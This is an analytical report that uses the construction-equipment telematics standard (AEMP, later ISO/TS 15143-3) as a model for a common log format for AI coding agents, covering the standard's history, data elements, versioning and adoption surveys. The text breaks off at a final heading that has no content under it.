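# Construction telematics standards as a model for a shared AI agent log format

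## Mixed fleets, mixed agents and the problem of many formats

A contractor who owns Caterpillar, Komatsu, Volvo and John Deere machines has what the trade calls a mixed fleet, meaning machines of several makes under one owner. Each machine carries a small device that transmits its location, engine hours and fuel use. Collecting data from machines remotely in this way is called telematics. The contractor can check the figures for every machine from a desk, but has to use four websites because each manufacturer shows the data on its own site. *Equipment Management Evolves With a New Standard Telematics API* (Grading & Excavation Contractor, 2015) described contractors still logging in to separate sites for their Caterpillar, Volvo and John Deere machines.

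By then a partial remedy had existed for five years. In 2010 a group of rival manufacturers began delivering the most basic figures in one common format, the AEMP standard. It is named after the Association of Equipment Management Professionals, whose members run equipment fleets. An international specification, ISO/TS 15143-3, later succeeded the AEMP standard.

An organisation that runs AI agents from several developers is in much the same position as the contractor. An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, browsers and other programs. A software team might use Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google, all of which write and run code at a programmer's request. In a 2024 survey of AI tools by the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT drew more mentions than all other tools combined.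 Orosz (2026) reports that by February 2026 nearly every tech company seemed to be changing its tools, and the field had widened to include Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and others. Programmers also switch agents in the middle of a job. *Cross-Agent Session Portability* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes people with two subscriptions who hit the usage limit on one and continue on the other.

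Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each save session records in a different folder and layout, and according to the guide, these layouts are undocumented and incompatible. A manager who wants to know which agents changed a certain file last week must first decode all three formats.

Nobody appears to have proposed the AEMP standard as a model for agent logs before this report. People who draft log formats for agents have looked to other fields. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) builds on existing internet security standards. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) borrows the signed statements that software suppliers use to vouch for how they built a program. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the logs and measurements of running software. Construction offers a different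 sort of precedent because competitors agreed on a small common record for the customers they shared, and the trade has had about sixteen years of experience with it.

### From the machine to the owner's software

The device on the machine sends its readings over a wireless link to the server of the telematics provider, which may be the manufacturer or an outside firm. The owner's software then fetches the readings from that server over the internet. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mobile road construction machinery* (2020), the second edition of the specification, covers only the fetching. Each manufacturer decides how its machines collect data and how the data travel to the server.

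Fetching data requires an API (application programming interface), an agreed way for one program to request something from another. Here the owner's program sends a request to a web address on the provider's server, and the server returns a document. The 2010 standard put that document in XML, which places every value between named tags, so the number 4,210 comes with a label identifying it as operating hours. XML does not fix the labels or units, so one manufacturer could write "engine hours" where another writes "service meter", or give fuel in litres where another gives gallons. A schema prevents this by fixing which fields a record has, and their names, types and units.

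In Equipment World's *Information flows in mixed fleet applications using new AEMP telematics standards*, Pat Crail described three alternatives to the standard. Crail was the fleet information manager of a highway contractor near Cincinnati and the AEMP's point person on the standard. An owner could copy the numbers from each manufacturer's website, pay for a separate data feed into the company's own software for each brand, or replace all the factory devices in the fleet with one outside firm's system. Crail thought the last option was the most expensive.

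In a 2008 AEMP study, only 6.8 percent of contractors with telematics were bringing the data into their fleet management programs. The rest mostly relied on paper forms and typing. Crail gave the example of somebody misreading an hour meter, which can put a machine on the schedule for an oil change it does not need and send a mechanic on an hour-and-a-half drive to do it. He put the waste from bad readings at tens of thousands of dollars a year.

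With a common schema, the owner still needs a program that calls on each provider's server, but the replies all come in the same format. Crail estimated that setting this up would take a day or two for a company with its own IT staff, or cost a few thousand dollars for one without. The schema was meant only for routine reports on the whole fleet: which machines are due for service, how many hours the bulldozers have worked, what an hour costs. For temperatures, pressures or the fault history of a single machine, the owner would still go to the manufacturer's site.

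### What an agent log contains

A language model on its own only produces text. A harness, which some researchers call a "scaffold", is the software that finds any request to use a tool in the model's output, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. A tool call is one such request, with its inputs. Because the harness runs the calls, it is also the natural place to record them.

In Kainan and Hershman's example, a programmer asks an agent to limit how often customers can submit orders to a web service. The first log entry records that request and the time. A later entry records a tool call, with an identifier, the tool's name (Write) and the file the agent means to write. When the tool finishes, the harness adds an entry with the outcome and the same identifier, so a reader can match the two. The agent's reply to the programmer has its own entry, as does the agent's reasoning where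 the harness can access it.

An agent log contains all of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results, along with metadata such as times and error codes. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), a team that includes staff of the British and American government institutes for AI testing, use "log" about as broadly in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They add that researchers still have no standard method for analysing such logs.

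An hour meter gives one number in one unit, but an agent log is much less regular. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) review 90 studies and describe agent logs as semi-structured. Regular fields record which model ran, which step belongs to which, and how long each step took. The rest is mostly free text that depends on the task. They also warn that logs with the same structure can still differ in meaning.

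Google's *Session management* says that Gemini CLI saves the inputs and outputs of every tool it runs. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that when Codex exports its events to an outside monitoring system, the entry for a tool result holds the duration, whether the call succeeded, and a snippet of the output. Both could fill a field named "result" in a common schema and pass every check, but an investigator who needed the fortieth line of the output might find it only in the Gemini CLI record.

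For now, people use converters to move between agent log formats. Construction was in roughly the same position when owners paid for a separate feed per brand. *Cross-Agent Session Portability* compares two of these converters. One, named continues, reads the session files of 16 coding agents and writes a summary for the next agent. By default it keeps the last ten messages and reduces the tool calls to counts, such as 47 shell commands run. That may be enough to resume a job, but it would be a poor basis for an inquiry. The other, casr, translates each session into its own intermediate format and keeps the tool calls as separate items. Both rely on people having worked out the developers' formats by inspection, and a minor release from any developer can break them.

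### Five things a logging arrangement can settle

Calls for "a logging standard" tend to run together several questions that have separate answers:

1. What the machine or the harness records in the first place.
2. In what format the record reaches the person who wants it.
3. How long the holder keeps it.
4. Who may read it.
5. Whether anyone has a duty to keep it at all.

Suppose an agent deletes a table of customer data and nobody notices for six weeks. The organisation can find out what happened only if the harness recorded the command, the log file still exists, its software can parse the file, and it has permission to open it. If any of these conditions fails, the other three are of little use. Unless somebody has a duty to keep the record, all four depend on habit and default settings.

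The AEMP standard mainly defines the data format and the means of delivery. It names the data elements that a server can return but does not cover data collection on the machine. Automotive Fleet's *Telematics Data Standard Released* (2010) lists fuel among the original elements with the proviso "where supported".

The contents list of the 2020 edition includes clauses on how often a customer may request data and how the server verifies who is requesting it, but none on how long the provider must keep the data. According to ISO's introduction, the aim is to give owners direct access to their own fleet's data, not to help third parties pool data from many owners. But Equipment World reported in 2010 that each provider could decide what to charge for access and how customers signed up, and that some manufacturers planned to send their customers to dealers.

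No one had to adopt the standard, either. Nick Redd of Caterpillar told Grading & Excavation Contractor in 2015 that customers would see no benefit until manufacturers built support into their systems, and he expected a lag before enough of them did. He added that there was then no process for finding out which manufacturers followed the standard.

If AI developers copied this arrangement, they would answer the second question and parts of the first and fourth. The remaining gaps matter more for agents than for excavators. Anthropic's documentation states that Claude Code deletes ordinary session transcripts after 30 days by default, and that users can turn transcripts off altogether. In the case of the deleted table, Claude Code would have deleted the transcript about two weeks before anyone looked for it, and no schema could have recovered it. Codex exports events only if the user turns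 export on, and it leaves out the text of prompts unless the user enables that too.

Birkholz and colleagues treat retention, integrity and access as requirements separate from the log format. They list minimum retention periods from several legal and industry rules, including six months under the EU's AI Act, whose logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. They recommend that organisations keep agent records for at least a year.

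The records are also stored in different places. A contractor's machine data are on somebody else's server, and the AEMP standard exists to get them out. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI keep their session files on the user's own disk, so the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the agent to work, already has the files and lacks only a common way to read them. When an agent runs on the developer's servers and the deployer sees only what the developer chooses to show, the deployer also needs a standard way to get the data, as the contractor does.

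### How the AEMP standard came about

At its annual meeting in the fall of 2007, the AEMP asked its members to write down what kept them awake at night. Telematics topped nearly every list. In *The Aemp telematics standard*, Jackson quotes the association's director, Stan Orr, as saying that having to look at half a dozen websites was "just maddening to these guys". Orr raised the matter with the large manufacturers at a trade show in 2008, and a committee met that fall.

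An early plan would have sent all the data through servers run by the AEMP. The committee dropped it because it was unwieldy and because the information belonged to the machine's owner and the manufacturer. About six months later, the committee decided that each manufacturer would keep its own server and deliver a few items in a common XML format.

The AEMP drafted the standard in 2009 and early 2010. Its collaborators, according to Automotive Fleet, were Caterpillar, John Deere, Volvo Construction Equipment, Komatsu, the positioning company Trimble, and the software firm McFadyen and Associates. The AEMP released the text in February 2010, but manufacturers still had to test the code and get approval from their legal departments before the standard went into operation on October 1, 2010. It covered the machine's identity, location, operating hours, fuel use and distance travelled. A revision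 in March 2011 fixed errors in the schemas and left these items unchanged, according to Lift and Access' *AEMP Revises Telematics Standard*.

The manufacturers' own trade body, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), then joined the effort. In February 2014 the two associations agreed on 19 data elements and a format for delivering fault codes, the diagnostic codes whose meaning each manufacturer defines for itself. Construction Equipment Guide (2014) noted that the agreement left out cranes and reported plans for a governance group and a certification programme. A draft followed later that year, and the associations then took it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Redd linked that move to Caterpillar's wish for a way to make sure that companies claiming to support the standard did so in every detail.

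ISO approved the text on July 21, 2016, as ENR's *Telematics Standard for Mixed Fleets Secures ISO Approval* reported, nearly nine years after the complaints at the annual meeting. It published the first edition that December and the second on January 29, 2020. Construction Equipment's *Telematics Data Standard Sees an Update* (2020) describes the second edition as mostly corrections and clarifications of passages that readers had interpreted in different ways. The largest addition was a procedure for proposing new data elements, and battery health, for electric machines, was an early candidate. The Japan Construction Machinery and Construction Association now maintains the text in place of the two American associations, according to AEM's *ISO/TS 15143-3*.

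## What the text of the telematics standard specifies

### The path of one reading

A controller on an excavator's engine counts the hours it has run, say 4,210, and puts the figure on the machine's internal network. This network is often a CAN bus, a pair of wires that all the machine's controllers share. The telematics device picks up the figure, adds the time and sends both over a mobile or satellite link to the provider's server. The format of that message is up to the manufacturer, and it could be a few packed bytes that nobody else's software can decode.

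The standard begins at the server. The owner's program sends an HTTPS GET request, the same kind of message that a browser sends to open a web page over an encrypted connection. The server replies with a document in XML or in JSON, a more compact notation that also pairs names with values. With the field names in Trackunit's *AEMP ISO API*, the documentation of one telematics provider, the XML for this reading would look roughly like this:

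```xml
<CumulativeOperatingHours datetime="2026-11-30T07:30:00Z">
  <Hour>4210.00</Hour>
</CumulativeOperatingHours>
```

ISO allows both notations but prefers XML, and recommends it to anyone who wants to check replies against the schema.

The standard doesn't cover anything that happens before data reaches the manufacturer's server, so Komatsu and Volvo could join without modifying their machines. Each had to write a translation program for its own server. That program could cover excavators that had been in use for years, as long as they had a telematics device. This probably helps explain how manufacturers could plan to start delivering data within eight months of the text's release in February 2010. Under the same rule, AI agent developers could keep their harnesses as they are and would only have to export records in the standard format.

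Because the standard excludes the machine itself, it cannot require a reading that the machine never takes or set how often the machine takes one. Much of the rest of the standard, especially its optional fields, follows from this limit.

### From five readings to nineteen

The 2010 format provided for five readings, which Construction Equipment's *AEMP Telematics Standard* lists: location, hours, distance, total fuel used and fuel used over the past day. To get these readings, an owner needed a user name, a password and a server address for each provider, according to the magazine's *Telematics Standard Unveiled*. The magazine cautioned that fleets would receive raw data and no help in using it.

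By 2014 the list had grown to 19 elements, which ForConstructionPros' *Telematics Data to be Reported with New Standard* printed in full. The ISO specification also has 19 elements, but the list is different. The drafters moved the serial number and the owner's asset number into a header, merged two measures of distance, and made the outside air temperature a detail of fault codes. They added four elements, which are caution codes, a second measure of fuel, a second measure of idling, and the level of diesel exhaust fluid, which diesel engines use to cut emissions.

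The definitions below follow Trackunit's schema and ABAX's *AEMP Telematics Data Endpoints*, in which another provider explains the elements to its customers.

| Data element | What the server returns |
|---|---|
| Last known location | Latitude and longitude, with altitude in metres if available |
| Cumulative operating hours | Hours the engine has run in its lifetime, usually the hour-meter figure |
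| Cumulative fuel used | Litres since manufacture |
| Fuel used in the preceding 24 hours | Litres over the last 24 hours of clock time |
| Cumulative distance travelled | Kilometres under the machine's own power |
| Cumulative idle operating hours | Usually the figure on the idle service meter |
| Cumulative idle non-operating hours | Hours with the engine running, the machine still and nobody using the controls |
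| Cumulative power take-off hours | Hours for which the engine has driven attached equipment |
| Cumulative non-productive regeneration hours | Hours out of work while the machine burns soot out of its exhaust filter |
| Fuel remaining | Percentage left in the tank, and the tank's capacity |
| Diesel exhaust fluid remaining | Percentage left in the tank, and the tank's capacity |
| Engine condition | Running or not running |
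| Average daily engine load factor | Fuel burned in 24 hours, as a percentage of what the engine would burn at its rated output |
| Peak daily speed | Highest travel speed in the past 24 hours |
| Cumulative load count | Number of loads |
| Cumulative payload | Kilograms moved |
| Digital input state | Whether a switch wired to the telematics device is on or off |
| Caution codes | The number of a standard warning symbol |
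| Fault codes | The manufacturer's own diagnostic code |

ISO labels cumulative fuel as the preferred measure and the 24-hour figure as the alternative, probably because a running total is still useful after a gap in the data. If the owner's program fails for three days, it can later subtract the old total from the new one to get the fuel burned in between. With the 24-hour figure, two of the three days would be missing.

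Most of the listed elements are optional. ABAX describes 16 elements and marks ten as optional, including fuel used, distance and payload. Trackunit's schema requires only a header for each machine and no particular field inside it, so a reply with no readings would pass a check against that schema. If a reply has no payload figure for a wheel loader, the owner also cannot tell from it whether the loader lacks a scale or the manufacturer chose not to supply the number. An agent log format based on the same principle would accept a file that identifies the agent but contains none of its tool calls.

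Providers can also supply readings that aren't on the list. Trackunit offers more than a hundred, from engine oil pressure to wind speed, to customers who request them with an extra parameter. These readings come in Trackunit's own format, so an owner who relies on them must again write code for a single provider.

### Snapshots, time series and old readings

A snapshot contains the last known values for a whole fleet or for one machine. A time series contains the past values of one data element for one machine between two dates. ISO's 2016 edition puts 16 of the 19 elements in the snapshot. The other three (digital inputs, caution codes and fault codes) are available only as time series, which makes sense because they are events and a snapshot would show only the latest one.

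Snapshots come in pages of up to 100 machines by default, so a contractor with 250 machines fetches three pages. Each page links to the next and last pages, and the owner's program can follow these links to find out what data the provider supplies.

A snapshot contains the last known data, whatever its age. Caterpillar tells its customers to use snapshots for "real time data" and time series for bulk data, but "real time" overstates how current a snapshot is. ISO recommends that the provider answer one request every 15 minutes, and the data may be older than that if the machine is out of phone coverage or its device reports only occasionally. An excavator in a quarry with no signal could produce the same hour reading in all 96 replies of a day.

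Trackunit applies the 15-minute limit to each address that a program requests, but allows 50 extra requests for development and troubleshooting. Each extra request becomes available again 30 days after it is used. A single time-series request can cover at most 14 days. Every customer gets the snapshots, but only certain subscription packages include time series, and the package also determines how far back the data go. Fault codes come only in time series, so customers on other packages cannot get them through this interface. These customers can build a history of the remaining elements by saving each snapshot as it arrives, but the history will only go back to when they started saving.

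### Signing in and choosing a version

The 2016 edition replaced the user names and passwords of 2010 with OAuth, a common method for giving a program limited access to somebody's data. The 2020 edition requires OAuth 2.0. The owner first registers the fleet with the telematics provider and receives credentials. The owner's program sends these to an authorisation server, which issues an access token that works as a temporary pass. The program then includes the token with each request. An owner can also let an outside software firm fetch the data this way without giving the firm a password.

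Even with OAuth, an owner needs a separate login for each make. ISO leaves registration to each provider, so a contractor with machines from seven manufacturers goes through seven procedures. Providers can also change their access arrangements without a change to the standard. Volvo CE announced a new login server, new addresses for every endpoint and a different type of OAuth credential. Customers would have to edit their programs, although Volvo CE told them that the data and the response format would not change. Another provider, DPL, advertises an ISO 15143-3 service that uses an ordinary user name and password.

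ISO handles versions through the "accept header", an optional line in a web request that lists the formats the program can read. ISO adds a date to that line, 20161201 for the first edition's schemas and 20190501 for the second's, and the server replies in the version requested. If the line is missing, the server uses the first edition. A program written in 2017 should therefore keep receiving replies it can read, however many editions follow. Converters for agent session files have no such protection, so a minor release from one developer can break them. Providers may not follow ISO's method fully. Trackunit's instructions for the header, for example, offer a choice of XML or JSON but no date.

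The 2020 edition also changed the error a server can return when a program sends requests too often. The 2016 text allowed "503 Service Unavailable", which looks like a breakdown. The 2020 text replaces it with "429 Too many requests", which indicates that the program only needs to wait.

### Two valid readings that do not match

A sample document in the AEMP's 2010 specification gives a machine's operating hours as P4DT3H, standard notation for four days and three hours, or 99 hours. The same document gives the fuel used as 86 gallons, which works out to 0.87 gallons an hour.

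But the hours were recorded at 07:30 and the fuel at 13:44, so the two readings cover different periods. If the engine ran throughout the six hours and 14 minutes in between, it burned the 86 gallons over about 105.2 hours, and the true rate is nearer 0.82 gallons per hour. If the engine was off, 0.87 is correct. Neither reading is wrong, and the sample is a good example of the format.

On a machine with 5,000 hours, the gap that caused the six percent error would shift the lifetime average by only about an eighth of one percent. But owners usually want recent figures, which come from subtracting one total from another. Suppose a machine works from 07:30 to 15:30 each day and burns 5 gallons an hour. On Monday both readings date from 07:30. On Tuesday the hours reading dates from 07:30 but the fuel reading from 13:44. The hour meter has gone up by 8 and the fuel total by 71 gallons, because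 the fuel total includes most of Tuesday's work. The owner's software would report 8.9 gallons an hour, and somebody might send a mechanic to look for a leak.

The remedy is to use the time attached to each reading. A program can fetch both time series and estimate the two values at the same moment. A program that uses the snapshot time at the top of the document would miss the difference, because that time records only when the server assembled the snapshot and is the same for every reading in it. Trackunit's schema requires the fuel figure and its unit, but not the time of the reading.

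Later versions fixed the problems that a schema can fix. According to Construction Equipment Guide (2016), the drafters at ISO made all units metric. Trackunit's schema now gives hours as a plain decimal number. The same article reported that the AEM planned to offer a test database for software developers. The AEMP planned to check that a provider's feed put each value in the correct field, which is useful, but the 2010 sample would pass that check.

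Definitions also cause problems. While the AEMP was working out the 2010 format, it held a summit with twelve manufacturers, six telematics suppliers and six equipment users. Government Fleet reported that customers, manufacturers and regulators defined idling differently, and that a common definition might come later. ISO addressed this with two data elements, idle operating hours and idle non-operating hours. Trackunit's schema describes both in identical words, as time when the engine is running, the machine is still and the controls are untouched. If another provider fills the idle operating hours field from the idle service meter, as ABAX describes it, the same field name may cover two different quantities.

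Manufacturers may define "load" as they choose, so the load count has no common definition. A manager who ranks wheel loaders of three makes by load count may mostly be ranking the manufacturers' definitions. Machine serial numbers can also be unreliable. When Trackunit has no serial number for a machine, it puts the telematics device's serial number in the machine's field. The value has the right type and is in the right field, but it will follow the device if somebody moves the device to another excavator.

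All of these documents could pass an automatic check. A common format is valuable because it removes the work of decoding, as Crail and his fellow fleet managers wanted. Whether two numbers can be compared depends on when and how each machine took its reading, and the standard leaves most of that to the manufacturers.

### Caution codes and fault codes

In the standard, the caution code for a warning is the registration number of a symbol in ISO 7000, an international catalogue of graphical symbols that includes the ones on machine dashboards. Each number refers to the same symbol on a Komatsu as on a Volvo, so the owner's software needs only one table of meanings. The server returns the time and a description along with the number.

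Manufacturers define their own fault codes. ISO relates the codes to SAE J1939-73, an engineering standard for vehicle diagnostics, but adds in a note that they "might not be standardized". Whoever writes the owner's software has to get the definitions from each manufacturer. The schema does standardise the fields that can accompany each code, which are the fault's time, severity, description and source, and the air temperature when it occurred. A mechanic can read the description, but a program cannot reliably count how often the same fault has occurred in machines of different makes.

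The ISO text has a clause on "codes unique to each system" instead of the list of faults that the two American associations had hoped for. According to ForConstructionPros, a list accompanying their 2014 agreement named 42 faults, including low-level ones involving coolant, oil pressure and water in the fuel.

There are good reasons to include both shared symbols and manufacturers' own codes. A shared symbol can express only what every manufacturer already shows on its dashboards, which isn't enough for a mechanic deciding which part to bring. A manufacturer's own code can be as exact as its engineers like. However, a common format helps least with these codes, and an owner would look at them first after a breakdown.

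### Adding an element

Any list of data elements goes out of date, and ISO's ordinary revision procedures are slow. The *Maintenence Agency Portal* of the Japan Construction Machinery and Construction Association (JCMA) describes a faster procedure. JCMA can have experts approve small changes to the schemas and post the new files on its website, and ISO adds them to the published text later. The 2020 edition of the telematics specification added this procedure as a binding annex.

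JCMA's *Maintenance Agency Procedure* (2024) sets out the steps for Part 4 of the same series and describes the process as similar to the one for telematics data. Suppose a manufacturer of electric excavators wants to add battery health:

1. The manufacturer emails JCMA a proposal with its reasons, a description of the change and the names of others who support it.
2. If JCMA agrees to the purpose and definition, the manufacturer writes the new schema and tests it, including with users.
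3. It sends JCMA the tested files, a release note, a summary of the tests, and a list of the companies that took part, as evidence of interest across the industry.
4. JCMA polls a working group of experts and replies within 60 days. The experts may accept the element, fail to agree and explain their concerns, or ask for more discussion.
5. If they accept, JCMA posts the files under a new version number and notifies the group.

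A manufacturer that wants a new element added to the standard has to do most of the work and win support from others. This seems a reasonable way to keep out elements that only one company would ever fill in. Meanwhile, a provider can supply the missing reading as its own extension, as Trackunit already does with battery health.

The procedure also limits what people may change. They can add elements and attributes and expand definitions, but they cannot widen the standard's scope, change a value to an incompatible type, or make an optional field required. These limits are meant to ensure that every document that was valid before a change stays valid and keeps its meaning. The switch from P4DT3H to a decimal number would not have met that requirement.

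This protects existing software, but the ban on new requirements also means that this route can never make an optional field mandatory. That matters for an agent log format if rivals will all sign only when nearly everything starts as optional, because tightening the agreement later would require reopening the whole text. If the full output of each tool call began as an optional field, for example, it would stay optional until the next full edition at the earliest.

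JCMA's *Process for adding new data elements to ISO/TS 15143-3* offers one schema file for each of the 19 elements and two shared files. The only updated set on the page is dated 20190501, and the 2020 edition refers to it.

ISO confirmed the 2020 edition unchanged in 2023, then began a full revision on November 6, 2024. The revision was still at the working-draft stage on January 10, 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/WD TS 15143-3*, a page from Serbia's standards body. DPS's *ISO/CD TS 15143-3*, a page from Albania's, records that the committee's ballot on the draft opened on May 15, 2026. The draft's scope repeats that of the 2020 edition word for word, so the third edition would also leave everything before the server to the manufacturers.

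## What surveys and users report about the telematics standard

A contractor can have telematics on every machine without using the AEMP standard, because the fleet manager can log in to each manufacturer's website or ignore the data. Most surveys asked about telematics in general, so they are better evidence of how many machines carry a device than of how many owners use the standard. Evidence on the standard itself is thinner, consisting mainly of a magazine editor's judgement from 2022, some complaints from rental firms, and documentation from companies that provide or relay the data.

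### The research of 2013

Construction Equipment's *Turbo Telematics* (2013) reports that three years after the standard's release, fleet managers were complaining to the AEMP that they still had trouble combining data from several providers. Manufacturers, which had invested heavily in telematics, complained to the AEMP that fleets were ignoring it. That spring the AEMP and the manufacturers' association, the AEM, agreed to work on the problem together, starting with research on how fleets used telematics.

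INEX Advisors carried out the research, and the telephone company AT&T paid for it. INEX questioned more than 80 people at about 50 to 60 fleets of all sizes, in long telephone interviews and online, and went back to some of them two or three times. Contracts kept the participants' names from AT&T and everyone else outside a small team. Construction Equipment's *Unraveling the Knots in Telematics* (2013) gives the main result in words: deployment of telematics was "surprisingly" low and use of it "shockingly" low. The article first ran in the AEMP's magazine. It quotes an AT&T director explaining that the company wanted to connect fleets of machines to the cloud. Both the sponsor and the publisher stood to gain if fleets took up telematics.

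The article is more useful on how cost held fleets back. Don Gengelbach, who managed 400 to 450 off-road machines for Mulzer Crushed Stone, said an outside firm's monthly fee could be $30 or more per machine. At $30, 450 machines would cost $13,500 a month. He said it was hard to ask senior management for $10,000 a month "just to bring in the information". Ameco, which had about 10,000 major assets in nine countries, justified the expense by assuming telematics would save one or two repairs on a machine. Its maintenance manager, Kendall Delp, admitted that some of the assumptions were not yet proven.

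Delp also wanted manufacturers to report raw idle time so that Ameco could calculate utilisation itself, because each manufacturer measured utilisation slightly differently. Another fleet executive suggested that if two bulldozers on a site each idle 40 percent of the time, the site might need only one. The example doesn't quite work, since two machines that are each busy 60 percent of the time do more than one machine could, but a manager who saw the figure would at least ask whether both were needed. The 2010 format had no field for idle time.

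The AEMP surveyed its members, a group of about 1,000 fleet managers. A majority of those who replied used telematics, but most of these users had it on only 1 to 10 percent of their machines. They blamed the cost, the difficulty of accessing the data, and the lack of a proven return. Equipment World's *Survey finds heavy equipment fleet managers want better training* (2013) gives no sample size or response rate, so the result could rest on 50 replies or 500.

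Respondents to that survey depended on manufacturers for their data and named them as the main source of frustration. Equipment World uses idle time to illustrate the problem. One manufacturer might count a machine as idle when it is in neutral with the engine at 1,200 rpm, while another also requires the parking brake to be on and the driver to be out of the seat. An operator who waits in the seat for a truck would add idle time on the first machine but not on the second.

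Construction Equipment also reported the AEMP's finding that between 6 and 40 percent of fleets used telematics to manage their machines, depending on the fleet's replacement cost. Machines with telematics devices were often recent purchases that had them installed at the factory, so a company could be counted among the majority who were "users" just because it had bought a new excavator.

These three accounts probably overlap, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent findings. All three articles describe research by the same association in the same year, and both Construction Equipment articles quote the AEMP's president, Stan Orr, on how the results persuaded the manufacturers to act.

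The survey results are also weak evidence about the common format. A fleet with telematics on five percent of its machines has little to gain from combining feeds in any format. The managers mostly wanted idle time, load and average fuel burn, which the format at the time either lacked or left them to work out. Low use might have meant that owners saw no point in telematics, or that they saw no point in a standard with so few readings. The drafters acted on the second possibility and added more readings to the standard.

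### Rental firms and everyone else

By 2022, owners could request idle hours and engine load in the common format from manufacturers that supplied them. That year Rod Sutton, the editor of Construction Equipment, wrote that few end users were using the standard, although end users had started it. He found more custom-built and third-party products for combining mixed-fleet data than successes among the fleets themselves.

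Rental firms were the exception. They have a commercial reason to combine the data, because they own machines of various types and makes and many sell fleet management to their customers as a service. Some were still unhappy. One rental manager told Sutton that the manufacturers of his machines provided different versions of the standard, and another said that nobody had added any fields to the original 19.

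Sutton says "few" without giving a number. He had followed the subject for at least nine years and knew many of the people involved, which makes his estimate somewhat more credible. But an editor mostly hears from people with complaints, and a fleet whose program has fetched hour-meter readings without trouble since 2017 has little reason to contact a magazine.

The magazine also invited its audience by email to take a survey that year, and 112 people responded (Sutton, 2022). *Telematics Usage in Construction* reports a gap between having the technology and acting on it, but doesn't say how many respondents used the standard. Even in a random sample of this size, a result near 50 percent would be uncertain by about nine points either way. This sample was not random, and people who answer an email about telematics are probably more interested in it than those who don't. If so, the real gap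 would be wider than the one Sutton found.

There is better evidence that rental firms took the standard seriously. The European Rental Association (ERA) listed the data its members need for earth-moving machines, access equipment, and generators and compressors. It based the lists on the ISO text, added some elements from outside it, and specified how often rental companies need each reading. The association insisted that its members required "at least all the data defined in ISO 15143-3" and that the lists were not a "downgraded standard". International Rental News' *ERA outlines telematics data requirements for rental* reported that manufacturers were to treat the lists as an order of priority. That the association asked for all the data and ranked them by urgency suggests its members were not already getting everything.

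Large companies have this difficulty too. Barnard's *How telematics is changing equipment rental* describes the manager responsible for telematics at Kiloutou, a French rental company with 250,000 pieces of equipment, scrolling through "yet another spreadsheet" and saying how much more the firm could do with the data.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys are larger, but only one of them mentions the standard. In June 2025 a research agency surveyed 736 companies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand for Teletrac Navman, which sells telematics systems. Teletrac Navman's *Mobilizing the Future of Fleets* (2025) lists "AEMP data integration platforms" among the investments that operators planned over the next five years. The leading choices were data analytics (42 percent) and GPS tracking (39 percent), so presumably fewer operators chose the AEMP platforms.

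This item is about buying a product that combines AEMP data. A company that already fetched the data with its own program, or had never heard of the standard, would have no reason to choose it. Still, its inclusion in the list suggests that by 2025 a telematics seller thought of the standard as something customers would buy as part of a product.

Teletrac Navman's next survey, *Mobilizing the Future of Fleets Report* (2026), has no figure for the standard, but it gives some idea of how widely data are used within companies. In the survey, 84 percent of organisations used telematics, asset tracking or something similar. Only 28 percent had fully implemented their systems, and another 51 percent had partly implemented them. About 75 percent still relied at least partly on logs kept by operators or supervisors, and 74 percent named access to data as a barrier to better use of their equipment.

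The agency collected 600 responses in October 2025, with a sampling error of up to four points, according to Construction Equipment's *5 Things Equipment Fleets Should Fix* (2026). The respondents came from companies with commercial vehicle fleets, many of which may own more vans than excavators, and the sponsor sells products that address most of the problems the survey found. Even so, it is striking that three quarters of these fleets still relied on some form of manual logging, since Pat Crail and other fleet managers wanted a common format partly so that nobody would have to copy hour-meter readings by hand. However, the survey does not separate machines with telematics from those without, and no data format can help with a machine that has no device.

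BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026) reports a lower figure, with nearly 60 percent of organisations using fleet telematics on at least some projects. The difference from 84 percent probably comes mostly from whom each firm asked and how. Users in the survey gave telematics 8.2 out of 10 for showing what their machines were doing in real time and 5.5 for reducing downtime.

Use of telematics has clearly spread since 2013, but the increase doesn't show that the standard worked. Manufacturers now fit the technology to most new heavy equipment, as Sutton noted in 2022, so telematics would have spread as fleets replaced their machines, even without any agreement on format.

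Nobody has separated the two effects. Doing so would require comparing, for example, the hours spent moving data at fleets whose manufacturers offered the common format early and at similar fleets whose manufacturers resisted it. None of these surveys has a comparison group, so they cannot show whether the standard saved owners money or whether owners would have ended up with the same dashboards anyway.

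### Still nineteen

Sutton's claim that the list had stalled is much easier to check than his claim about users. In 2022 the ISO working group told him that nobody had added a twentieth element, although the 2020 edition had introduced a procedure for adding elements. In July 2026 JCMA's *ISO/TS 15143-3 MA (Maintenance Agency)* still offered a single updated set of schemas, dated May 1, 2019. That set is older than the procedure, so the procedure had produced no new element in six and a half years.

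When ISO accepted the standard, people expected more updates than have followed. Nick Bollweg, an engineering manager at Deere who acted as liaison between the ISO working group and the American associations, told Construction Briefing that ISO offered a maintenance process that could "refresh the standard". JCMA's page shows only the schemas it has accepted, so other proposals may have failed, or the experts may be saving them for the third edition, which went to a committee ballot in May 2026.

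Sutton guessed that this was because fleets had been busy with the pandemic and the rush to electric machines had perhaps drawn manufacturers' engineers away from data. The first explanation looks weaker now that four more years have passed with no change. The second is odd, because electric machines should have created demand for battery health, the element that people had in mind.

A lack of incentive seems a more likely explanation. Once a provider offers battery data in its own extension, as Trackunit does, its customers are satisfied. The owner of a mixed fleet would still prefer a common element, but has to persuade a manufacturer to sponsor it, and a manufacturer whose customers already have the reading has little reason to do so.

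Extensions can create work for customers later. In Trackunit's extension, each reading has two fields for the same number, a specific one such as "BatteryPotential" and a general one called "Value". Trackunit now warns that it may remove the general field, and customers would then have to rewrite any program that reads it. ISO's rules for updating the schemas are meant to prevent such breaks, but they cover only the standard's own elements, not providers' extensions.

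### What the feeds deliver

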